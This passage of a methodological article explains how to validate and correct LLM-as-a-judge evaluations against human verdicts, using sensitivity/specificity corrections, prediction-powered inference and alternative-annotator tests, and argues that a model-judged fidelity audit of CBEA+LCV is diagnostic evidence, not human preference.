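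2. Calculate how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's (ρ_judge), and how often the person's share is at least as high as the judge's (ρ_person). An item with equal shares counts towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is a margin in the judge's favour. If so, the judge beats that person.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
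5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge, Ben and Chloe all pick output X, and Ana picks Y. When Ana is set aside, the judge matches both of the others and Ana matches neither, so the item counts for the judge only. When Ben is set aside, he and the judge both match Chloe but not Ana, so the item counts for both of them. The result is the same when Chloe is set aside, since she and the judge both match Ben but not Ana.

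Calderon and colleagues give a judge a larger margin when the people it would replace are more expensive, using 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The choice of margin can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose a judge is exactly as good as each of three people on 90 cases, and the judge and the person set aside have equal shares in 60% of them. The standard error of the difference is then about 6.7 points. The judge would usually pass with the expert margin, which is three standard errors wide, and usually fail with the crowd-worker margin, which is one and a half. An auditor should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results.

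None of the six models passed on the MT-Bench conversations, even with the expert margin. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on features related to colour but struggled with features such as asymmetry. A judge that passes on one rubric dimension may therefore fail on another.

The test needs each person to rate a fair number of items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters assessed only ten pairs each, too few to test the judge against any individual rater. The paper instead reports how often the judge did at least as well as the held-out rater, and does not give a pass-or-fail result.

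*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It resamples the items, as a case-cluster bootstrap does, and draws three human verdicts for each one. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict and compares agreement within the all-human and mixed panels, usually using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters. By default, the judge may increase the panel's disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%. If three people have an alpha of 0.50, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.45. The judge passes if the mixed panel stays within the margin in at least 95% of resamples.

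In simulations with 100 items, 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the people passed, compared with fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. Tang and colleagues' 90 cases would therefore be nearly enough if three people read each one. Omar and colleagues also tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With the standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised the number to 95, but this gave each model several chances to pass by luck.

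High agreement between people didn't guarantee that a model would pass. On the Loneliness dataset, three people had an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model lowered it to 0.61 at best. A pass can also mean little when people hardly agree. In the simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is 0.2 or above. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a human alpha below 0.2.

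Neither test measures which system gains from the judge's errors. A judge can pass and still give one system too many wins, so a pass doesn't replace the table of human and model verdicts.

### Which people to ask

The choice of raters should depend on what the auditor wants to know. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) compared three groups of evaluators on replies to people who had posted about emotional problems. Three model judges compared the replies in pairs. Five people with graduate training in psychology ranked them by which the person seeking support would probably prefer. Fifty people seeking support ranked replies to their own posts.

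| System | Average rank from trained evaluators | Average rank from support seekers | MindTailor's win rate against it, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindTailor | 2.12 | 2.04 | – |
| MentalAgora | 2.14 | 2.58 | 75% to 85% |
| ES-VR | 2.48 | 2.42 | 79% to 85% |
| Plain prompt | 3.26 | 2.96 | 56% to 75% |

Every group ranked MindTailor first, but the groups disagreed about its rivals. The trained evaluators rated MentalAgora almost level with MindTailor, while the seekers placed it third, behind ES-VR by a gap small enough to be chance. All three judges rated the plain prompt as MindTailor's closest competitor, but both groups of people ranked it last. The judges compared each rival only with MindTailor, so their ranking of the rivals is indirect. Even so, checking only whether the judges and people chose the same winner would have missed a large difference between them.

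For a fidelity audit, trained readers are usually enough, because they only have to compare each output with a written reference. They need expert knowledge if the conditions involve law or medicine. Crowd workers can make the comparison if the outputs are short and the instructions clear, and the auditor can include a few items with obvious answers to check that the workers are reading carefully. Only users can confirm that the reference states what they asked for, but Tang and colleagues' cases are synthetic and have no real users to ask.

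### When people disagree

Raters may disagree because someone was careless or because the instructions have a gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and models all had the same question, official grading rules and reference answer.

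On ten of the answers, the examiners agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75. On the other five, which all answered the same question, their alpha was −0.34, meaning they agreed less than they would by chance. Some of these five answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules don't specify how many points to deduct for that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

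Of the 26 models, 22 scored the disputed answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. A group of judges can therefore agree closely with each other while leaving out a reasonable human view, though a handful of answers to one question can't show how common this is. Choosing the judge that best matches the human majority increases this risk. The alternative annotator test has the same tendency, since Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge by their measure always gives the majority's verdict.

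Dropping the rater who disagrees most is therefore risky. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* dropped one of its six raters because that person agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). The rater may have been careless or had a different but defensible standard, and the agreement figures don't show which. In the Thai study, removing the strict examiner would have made the grading rules look clear when they weren't. It is safer to decide in advance what will exclude a rater, such as failing items with obvious answers.

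When careful raters still disagree, the auditor should read the disputed items. In Tang and colleagues' audit, two people might reasonably differ on whether a clarifying question is more faithful than a cautious recommendation. If the reference doesn't settle this, the auditor can add a sentence that does, then have the people and the judges assess the cases again. If the raters disagree because their values differ, and no wording should settle that, the auditor can keep each person's verdicts and report winner shares under both readings. Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately within each group of raters, which would show whether the judge can stand in for both groups or only the larger one.

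## Correcting a judge's win share with human labels

When people have judged some of the same cases as a model judge, an auditor can use their verdicts to estimate what the winner share would have been if people had judged every case. Having the model judge more cases would not correct its bias. In a hypothetical contest between systems X and Y, people would prefer X's output in 44% of cases, but the judge picks it in 62%. With 90 cases, the 95% interval for X's share would run from 52% to 72%. With 9,000, it would run from 61% to 63%, which would make the auditor more certain of the wrong winner.

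### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

Correcting a judge's win share in a contest between X and Y requires two rates, because the judge can err in either direction. Sensitivity is how often the judge picks X when people pick X, and specificity is how often it picks Y when people pick Y. Both terms come from medical testing. The auditor can call either system X.

X's observed share has two parts. One consists of cases that X deserved and the judge gave to it, and the other of cases that Y deserved but the judge gave to X:

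observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The "true" share here means the share that people would give, so mistakes in the human labels carry over into the corrected share.

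The same observed share of 62% can have opposite meanings, depending on the two rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share for X | Corrected share for X | Winner after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 62% | 74% | X |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 62% | 44% | Y |

The judge in the first row makes both errors at the same rate. X loses 18.5 of its 74 points to Y and gains 6.5 from Y, so the judge understates X's lead. The judge in the second row moves only 4.4 of X's 44 points to Y but credits X with 22.4 points that belong to Y.

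Both judges have a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.75. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for evaluating judges. It summarises how well a judge tells good outputs from bad, but it doesn't show which system gains from the errors. X truly leads only if its observed share exceeds 50% by more than half the gap between sensitivity and specificity. For the judge in the second row, the gap is 30 points, so X would need more than 65%.

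### What the correction costs in precision

The auditor has to estimate both rates from a calibration sample, a set of cases that people and the judge have both judged. Suppose people judge 250 randomly chosen cases from the invented contest.

| | Judge picked X | Judge picked Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People picked X | 99 | 11 | 110 |
| People picked Y | 56 | 84 | 140 |

Sensitivity is 99/110, or 0.90, and specificity is 84/140, or 0.60. A different sample of 250 would have given slightly different rates, and the interval for the corrected share has to allow for this. Its variance is approximately

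[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed share in n cases with only the judge's verdict, and θ is the corrected share. Specificity, q₀, comes from the m₀ labelled cases that people gave to Y, and sensitivity, q₁, from the m₁ that they gave to X. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the observed share, in specificity and in sensitivity. The denominator then magnifies all three. Here it is 0.5², which multiplies the variance by four.

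| Cases with only the judge's verdict | Uncorrected 95% interval for X | Corrected 95% interval for X |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 52% to 72% | 21% to 67% |
| 900 | 59% to 65% | 32% to 56% |
| 9,000 | 61% to 63% | 33% to 55% |

The corrected intervals all contain the true 44%, but none of them shows who won. Adding cases shrinks only the first term, so with these 250 labels the interval will always extend at least about 10 points on either side.

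Lee and colleagues give an example with an observed share of 30%, sensitivity of 0.9, specificity of 0.7 and an unlimited supply of judged cases. They estimate that an interval narrower than 10 points needs about 200 labels in total. That seems optimistic, because their formula gives a width of 13 points with 100 labels of each type and just under 10 with 200 of each. The example is also unusually favourable because the corrected share is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. At a corrected share of 50%, 200 labels in total would give a width of about 18 points.

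In Lee and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did unless the judge's errors happened to cancel. The method also worked on real votes from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

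Using the human labels without the judge is sometimes better. The 250 labels in the invented contest give X a share of 44%, plus or minus 6.2 points, an interval narrower than any corrected one in the table. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited judged cases and an evenly matched contest. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

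### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. It doesn't estimate the two error rates, but measures how far the judge's share is from people's share on the labelled cases and subtracts that difference:

corrected share = judge's share on the other cases − (judge's share on the labelled cases − people's share on the labelled cases)

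In the calibration sample, the judge gave X 155 of 250 cases (62%) and people gave it 110 (44%), so the judge's average error is 18 points. If the judge also gives X 62% of the other cases, the corrected share is 62 − 18 = 44%, the same as before.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected share = people's share on the labelled cases + λ × (judge's share on the other cases − judge's share on the labelled cases)

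Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track people's, and in the invented contest it is about 0.52. With 250 labels and an unlimited supply of judged cases, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | 95% interval around 44% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 10.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 6.2 points |
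| PPI | ± 6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ± 5.3 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering of the three corrections is general. In large samples, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and for two-way verdicts no method can improve on a well-tuned PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst when the judge is poor, because it then divides by a number close to zero. In their simulations, when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

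The methods were also tested on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per contest. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same comparisons, and the methods could use only a tenth of the human votes as labels. In three of the six combinations of judge and contest, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ had close to the intended coverage in all six, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

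The judges don't seem to have saved any human work in this test. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given 90% intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the ordinary formula. Both judges were weak on these contests, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect.

### Labels from other cases or other systems

All of these comparisons assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the audit's cases. If an auditor reuses older labels instead, the methods can give different results.

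Suppose the judge picks X in 70% of a later batch of cases. With the old labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 60%, while PPI gives 70 − 18 = 52%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, 60% is right. The judge's average error is now only 10 points, because Y should win fewer cases and the judge therefore has fewer chances to pick X wrongly. PPI is correct only if the average error stays the same, which usually requires people's preferences to be split as before. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where the true share was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the calibration data. Among the methods they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

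That advantage depends on the judge having the same error rates on both sets of cases. If the older cases contained more conditions that are easy to check, such as a rent limit, their error rates would understate the judge's errors on the new ones. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, which would require more labels.

Reusing rates for a different system is even riskier. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Mistral Large marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

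| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the estimate much worse than leaving it uncorrected. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's, with a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ gave the correct direction, but even its interval did not contain the true lead.

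Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, along with the difference between them and its interval. A large difference is a reason not to share error rates between models, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level. In an audit based on winner selections, the equivalent mistake is to apply one contest's error rates to another, for example after a developer has updated one of the systems.

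### Significance tests on raw judge scores

Researchers often skip the correction. They check that the judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with many kinds of biased judge and counted how often a test at the 5% level found a difference that people's scores would not show.

With ratings on a five-point scale, these false positives were most common when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". They fell back to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. The likely reason is that a low-agreement judge makes many random errors, which obscure its bias, whereas a more consistent judge with the same bias produces a repeatable difference between the systems, which the test detects. For two-way verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but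 a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time. Simulated judges without a bias had a false-positive rate of 5%, so these figures show that high agreement can conceal a bias, but they don't measure how often real judges produce false positives.

Arawjo also produced a spurious finding with real judges. Six models scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and the study averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the average had a kappa of 0.66 with trained raters, which by convention counts as "substantial agreement". In a standard test, the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The models had rated one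 topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low.

A PPI version of the test, using the 30 human scores per topic, gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, drawing the human-scored essays at random each time. The corrected test was significant in 5% of the repeats, the rate expected when there is no real difference.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30. The minimum of 15 is a practical choice, only loosely based on simulations. In a fidelity audit, a person picks one winner per case from all the systems, so 15 labelled cases would meet the minimum. They would still be a weak basis for the Rogan–Gladen correction, because if people picked X in 7 of the 15 cases, the estimate of sensitivity would depend on those 7.

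Even a larger sample can contain few of the cases needed to estimate a judge's sensitivity or specificity. In Fu and colleagues' blind check, GPT-4.1's specificity was estimated from the five comparisons in which people preferred the human-written note. The estimate is 100%, but a Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten labels of each type, then collecting more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty.

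Arawjo warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled calibration sample, because the judge will then do better on those cases than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

### How much human work a judge can save

With PPI++, the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If people label m of N judged cases, the result is about as precise as one from

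m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

human labels alone. With 30 labels, 300 judged cases and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to 47. Arawjo treats 0.4 as the lowest value that makes a judge worthwhile, and advises against using one below 0.2. For two-way verdicts, these values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.6 and 0.4.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the formula above, a ρ² of 0.5 gives the same saving when judged cases are unlimited. The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no stronger judge. It less clearly applies to a fidelity audit, where the judge has a written reference and checking an output may be easier than producing one.

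The measured savings in human labels are often less than half. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human-labelled shopping searches with 60,000 judged by Claude 3 Sonnet. This reduced the standard error for the share of relevant results from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about the same as using 48 human-labelled searches alone. Judging 3,000 searches would have reduced the error almost as much as judging 60,000.

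Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, explain one reason PPI++ may gain little. A judge can be informative about some cases and misleading about others. If the two cancel out, the overall correlation is close to zero and PPI++ ignores the judge. They propose using the judge's verdicts only where they are informative, and applying the same filter to the labelled and unlabelled cases so that the estimate stays unbiased. An auditor could filter by type of case, for example by leaving out the judge's verdicts where no option fits, but would need enough labelled cases of each type to know where the judge can be trusted.

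Correcting a good judge with few labels can also make its results less accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates in 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected ranking never matched the human ranking exactly, while the corrected one did in 37% of splits. But GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking matched in 86% of splits, and correcting it with labels for a tenth of the data reduced this to 46%. When they used 40% of the data for calibration, the correction helped: the corrected ranking matched in 75% of splits and the uncorrected one in 61%.

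### Combining the correction with case resampling

A case-cluster bootstrap can include the uncertainty from the human labels if the auditor repeats the correction in every resample. Fiedler resamples the calibration items and the other items separately and keeps paired results together. In a fidelity audit, the auditor would draw one sample of cases with human labels and another of cases without them, recompute the judge's errors from the first, and use those errors to correct the win share from the second.

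It would be a mistake to correct the observed share once and shift the original interval by the same amount, because this assumes the judge's errors are known exactly. With only 15 or 30 labelled cases, a t-based formula for prediction-powered inference (PPI) is safer than the bootstrap.

PPI adapts easily to more than two systems and more than one judge because it can correct the margin directly. If two judges put system P 20 points ahead of system Q on the labelled cases, and people put it 5 points ahead, the average error is 15 points, and the auditor subtracts that from the judges' margin on the other cases. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a table of how often the judge gives each other verdict when people give a particular one. With three systems and a tie, that table has 12 error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a version with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 labels. The correction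 brought four categories clearly closer to their true size, but left the largest one about as far off as before, in the opposite direction.

In an audit of 90 cases, a correction would save little work. If people labelled 30 cases and ρ² was 0.4, the corrected win share would be about as precise as one based on 41 human labels alone. People could instead judge all 90 cases, which would make the correction unnecessary.

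### Why this can't correct the audit by Tang and colleagues

Tang and colleagues have no human winner selections from which to estimate their judges' errors. Agreement between the two judges can't replace human selections, because the judges may share a bias. The benchmark's answer key could show how often a judge missed a broken condition, but it doesn't record which of three pieces of prose a careful reader would call most faithful.

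Using error rates from another study would be little better than guessing. In Chen and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 in comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with one rival and 0.44 in comparisons with another. Each figure comes from only about 25 labels, so some of the difference is chance, but the true rates could easily differ by enough to change which model wins.

We can calculate from the published counts how biased the judges would have to be for the result to reverse. CBEA+LCV received 62.1% of the selections that went to either it or raw prompt stuffing. If we treat these as a two-system contest, people would favour raw prompt stuffing if the judges' sensitivity to CBEA+LCV's wins exceeded their specificity by more than 24 points. For example, if the judges picked CBEA+LCV in 85% of the cases it deserved to win, but picked raw prompt stuffing in only 60% of the cases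 it deserved to win, CBEA+LCV's corrected share would be 49%. In Chen and colleagues' contests, the gap in Claude's favour was above 24 points for two of the six combinations of judge and rival. Those judges were predicting which chatbot answer people would like, not checking fidelity to a reference, so their results show only that a gap of this size is possible.

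## Why the result counts as diagnostic and not as human preference

Tang and colleagues call their audit "secondary model-based fidelity evidence, not human preference", and add that it is neither human validation nor evidence about the quality of decisions. If human readers judging by the same reference mostly picked the same winners, that would validate the audit, but their verdicts still wouldn't measure preference or the quality of decisions.

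### The argument in four premises

1. A human preference is a fact about people, namely which output they would choose.
2. The judges chose outputs by a reference that the researchers supplied.
3. Nobody measured how the judges' choices relate to people's choices on these cases.
4. The confidence interval covers chance in the sampling of cases. It doesn't cover the unmeasured relation between the judges and people.

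CBEA+LCV's winner share of 50% therefore does not estimate how often people would prefer its output, and the interval of 41.7% to 58.3% does not bound that frequency.

Premise 1 is true but proves little by itself. Temperature is a fact about a room, yet a thermometer can measure it because people have checked thermometers against known temperatures. A model could likewise measure human preferences if someone had checked its judgments against people's.

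Premise 2 weakens the link between the judges' choices and human preference, but the choices probably still carry some information about what people would like. For example, a user who has set a rent limit will usually dislike a flat that exceeds it. Judges and users should disagree most when an output is faithful but unhelpful. This could happen often, since CBEA+LCV made no recommendation in half of the cases in the main experiment.

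The argument depends most on premise 3, which is true of the paper because it contains no human verdicts on the judged outputs. Someone could try to fill that gap with agreement figures from other studies, but Chehbouni and colleagues object to this on general grounds. They point out that in measurement theory, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores in a particular context, not to the test itself. They complain that researchers often treat a judge as validated by earlier studies and use it on new tasks without checking it again.

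Premise 4 follows because the bootstrap redraws the cases but keeps the judges' verdicts as they are. Suppose the judges' error in CBEA+LCV's margin over raw prompt stuffing could be as large as 20 points in either direction. The published interval of 5.0 to 33.9 points for the judges' margin would then become a range of about −15 to 54 points for people's margin. The 20 points are invented, because the audit has no data to estimate the real error.

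### Three objections

Some model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In Meguimtsop and colleagues' study of requests for research misconduct, for example, two judges each matched the majority of three people on about 91% of responses. Results like this show that a model can replace a human rater on some tasks, so the use of model judges is not by itself a reason to dismiss an audit.

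These results don't show how well other judges do on other tasks. Even in that study, agreement between the judges and people depended on how the request was framed. It was lowest for covert requests, where people also agreed least with each other. The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses, more often than either agreed with people, so their mutual agreement would have overstated how well they matched human judgments.

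Agreement can vary even more within one benchmark. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots act on needs that users imply but don't state. GPT-5.4 marked each reply as a pass, partial pass or fail, and the team compared its marks with those of human raters using a kappa that penalises larger disagreements more heavily. Kappa was 0.79 for replies given after the user had finished the task, but only 0.40 for replies early in the conversation. The same judge marked both types, but each reply had its own marking scheme, and the criteria differed between types. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since there were only about 15 replies of each type. Still, an auditor who had checked only the later replies would have been too confident in the judge's marks for the earlier ones.

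Another objection is that human preferences may be a poor standard, because people sometimes make them up on the spot. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues this about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's ratings of model outputs. In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, a rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

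These are extreme cases, but the problem was fairly common. In 16.7% of cases where the same person rated two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an effect of the scale, since the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores, and someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

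This work shows that a human vote isn't automatically a sound standard. An auditor who wants to measure preference should show some items to the same people twice and let them answer "no preference". But a model's choices don't become human preferences just because human preferences are unstable. If a person has no settled preference between two outputs, the judge's choice can't match it. Ghafouri and colleagues also apply their criticism to model judges that replace human raters.

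They also say that ratings are most trustworthy when raters share an understanding of what they are rating, hold stable views about it, and can express those views through the task. These conditions should be better met when raters choose the output that best follows a written reference than when they choose the output they prefer. The objection therefore applies more strongly to preference studies than to human validation of a fidelity audit.

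The remaining objection is that popular preference is the wrong authority on fidelity. If the reference says that the rent must be at most £1,200, recommending a flat at £1,240 is unfaithful even if most readers like the flat. A program can check the rent, and an expert can check a condition that depends on law or medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) similarly ranks validation of medical judges as strongest when experts create the standard against which researchers compare the judge's scores, and weaker when experts only rate the same outputs or review the judge's verdicts afterwards. But the median study in the review had only two human evaluators, and at least a quarter had none.

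This objection is correct, and it supports the words "not human preference", since a fidelity audit doesn't need to measure preference. Human validation is still necessary, because only careful human readers can confirm that the judges read the prose correctly.

### What a diagnostic result is good for

A diagnostic result helps researchers decide which outputs to examine. It can be useful even if the judges are biased, because someone then examines those outputs. *Best Practice* (2026) describes automated evaluation as particularly valuable as "a baseline or screening tool" alongside regular human review. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

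The simplest use of the judges' verdicts is to choose which cases to read. Both of Tang and colleagues' judges picked raw prompt stuffing in an estimated 15 cases, which are a good place to look for facts that CBEA+LCV's selection step lost. If a reader finds that CBEA+LCV asked for information already in the user's profile, that is a fault in the system even if the judges are often wrong elsewhere.

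Judges' scores can also suggest that an automatic metric is missing something visible in the text. The table compares the automatic checks' failure rates with the two judges' average scores on the same two qualities.

| Measure | Raw prompt stuffing | CBEA+LCV | Validator-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage, automatic failure rate | 41% | 0% | 46% |
| Evidence coverage, judges' score out of 2 | 1.31 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
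| Consequence continuity, automatic failure rate | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Consequence continuity, judges' score out of 2 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 0.66 |

The validator-only system did worst both on the checks and with the judges. But CBEA+LCV came out far ahead of raw prompt stuffing on the checks and slightly behind it with the judges. Differences in coverage may explain part of this. The checks apply only to structured recommendations, from a run of 360 cases, whereas the judges scored every output in 90 cases, including outputs that only asked a question. The judges may also have given raw prompt stuffing credit for relevant facts that the checks don't count, or missed omissions that the checks detect. Someone could find out by reading a dozen outputs on which the two measures conflict. This conflict is arguably the most useful result of the audit, whether or not people would have picked the same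 winners.

A third use is to catch regressions, meaning changes that make a system worse. After an update, the team can show the judges the old and new outputs for the same cases. A bias that affects both versions equally will mostly cancel out, but not if the update changes what the judge is biased about. For example, a judge that overrates clarifying questions will rate any version that asks more of them as an improvement. The judge also has to stay the same. Tang and colleagues accessed their judges through outside providers and warn that exact outputs may vary with how a provider runs the model. A team that repeats the audit should have the judge reassess some old pairs each time to check that its verdicts haven't drifted.

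Finally, the judges' verdicts can help a team decide where to spend human labels. The two judges named different winners in 36 cases and the same winner in 54. If the team could afford 30 human verdicts, it could draw 18 cases at random from the 36 and 12 from the 54. Most of the labels would then go to cases where at least one judge must differ from the human verdict, but some would go to cases where both judges may have made the same mistake. To estimate people's overall winner shares, the team would count each verdict from the first group twice and each from the second 4.5 times, because the split cases make up 60% of the sample but only 40% of the audit.

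### Wording the claim

Readers often see a win rate in an abstract, a chart or a product announcement and never reach the paragraph explaining that models did the judging. Tang and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by leaving the winner share out of their abstract and stating in the caption of the table that contains it that it is not human preference.

That disclaimer doesn't prevent other kinds of overstatement. The paper's appendix treats the winner selections, which favour CBEA+LCV, as the main fidelity statistic, and the average rubric scores, which slightly favour raw prompt stuffing, as merely descriptive. The paper doesn't say whether the team decided this before seeing the results. It also calls the audit "conservative by design" and points to the close average scores, but those are a result, not part of the design.

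A good test of a headline is whether it would still be true without the disclaimer.

| Headline | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Users prefer CBEA+LCV | Users' own choices between the outputs |
| CBEA+LCV gives more faithful advice | Human verdicts showing that the judges' errors don't explain its lead |
| CBEA+LCV leads to better decisions | Data on what happened to people who acted on the advice |
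| Two model judges picked CBEA+LCV as most faithful to our reference in 50% of selections, against 31% for raw prompt stuffing | The published audit is enough |

*ProactBench* makes larger claims than the audit and has more human evidence for them. Harfi and colleagues ran separate studies to test whether people give the same marks as the judge and whether they like the behaviour that earns high marks. In the marking study, 17 online raters applied the judge's marking scheme, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 29 of 45 replies. In the preference study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote replies with and without the marking scheme in its instructions. Raters preferred the replies written with the scheme in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties.

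The team also checked how much its main result depended on the judge. On replies given after the user had finished the task, GPT-5.5 led the next-best model by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The lead fell to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 led with all three judges, so the team keeps that claim and treats the smaller margins as the more cautious estimates.

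Even so, some of the paper's claims go too far. The marking study excluded a rater for agreeing too little with the judge, which tends to inflate the agreement the study was meant to measure. The paper also concludes that the benchmark scores something "users want to receive", but the preference study tested only one model and one of the benchmark's three types of behaviour, and its raters read synthetic conversations they had not taken part in. The study shows that people liked that model's replies better when the model had seen the marking scheme, but not that they would rank the benchmark's 16 models in the same order as the judge.

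### Reporting guidance

Official guidance on reporting model judges is new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026 and said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators to validate a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, and to consider whether a rule-based program could do the scoring instead. It also advised them to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can claim. The network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers little help with wording a headline.

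*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the test's purpose and the setting to which it applies, the judge's prompt and version, and the extent to which people checked the automatic scores. It also recommends that they disclose their relationship with the developer, which matters here because the team is auditing its own method.

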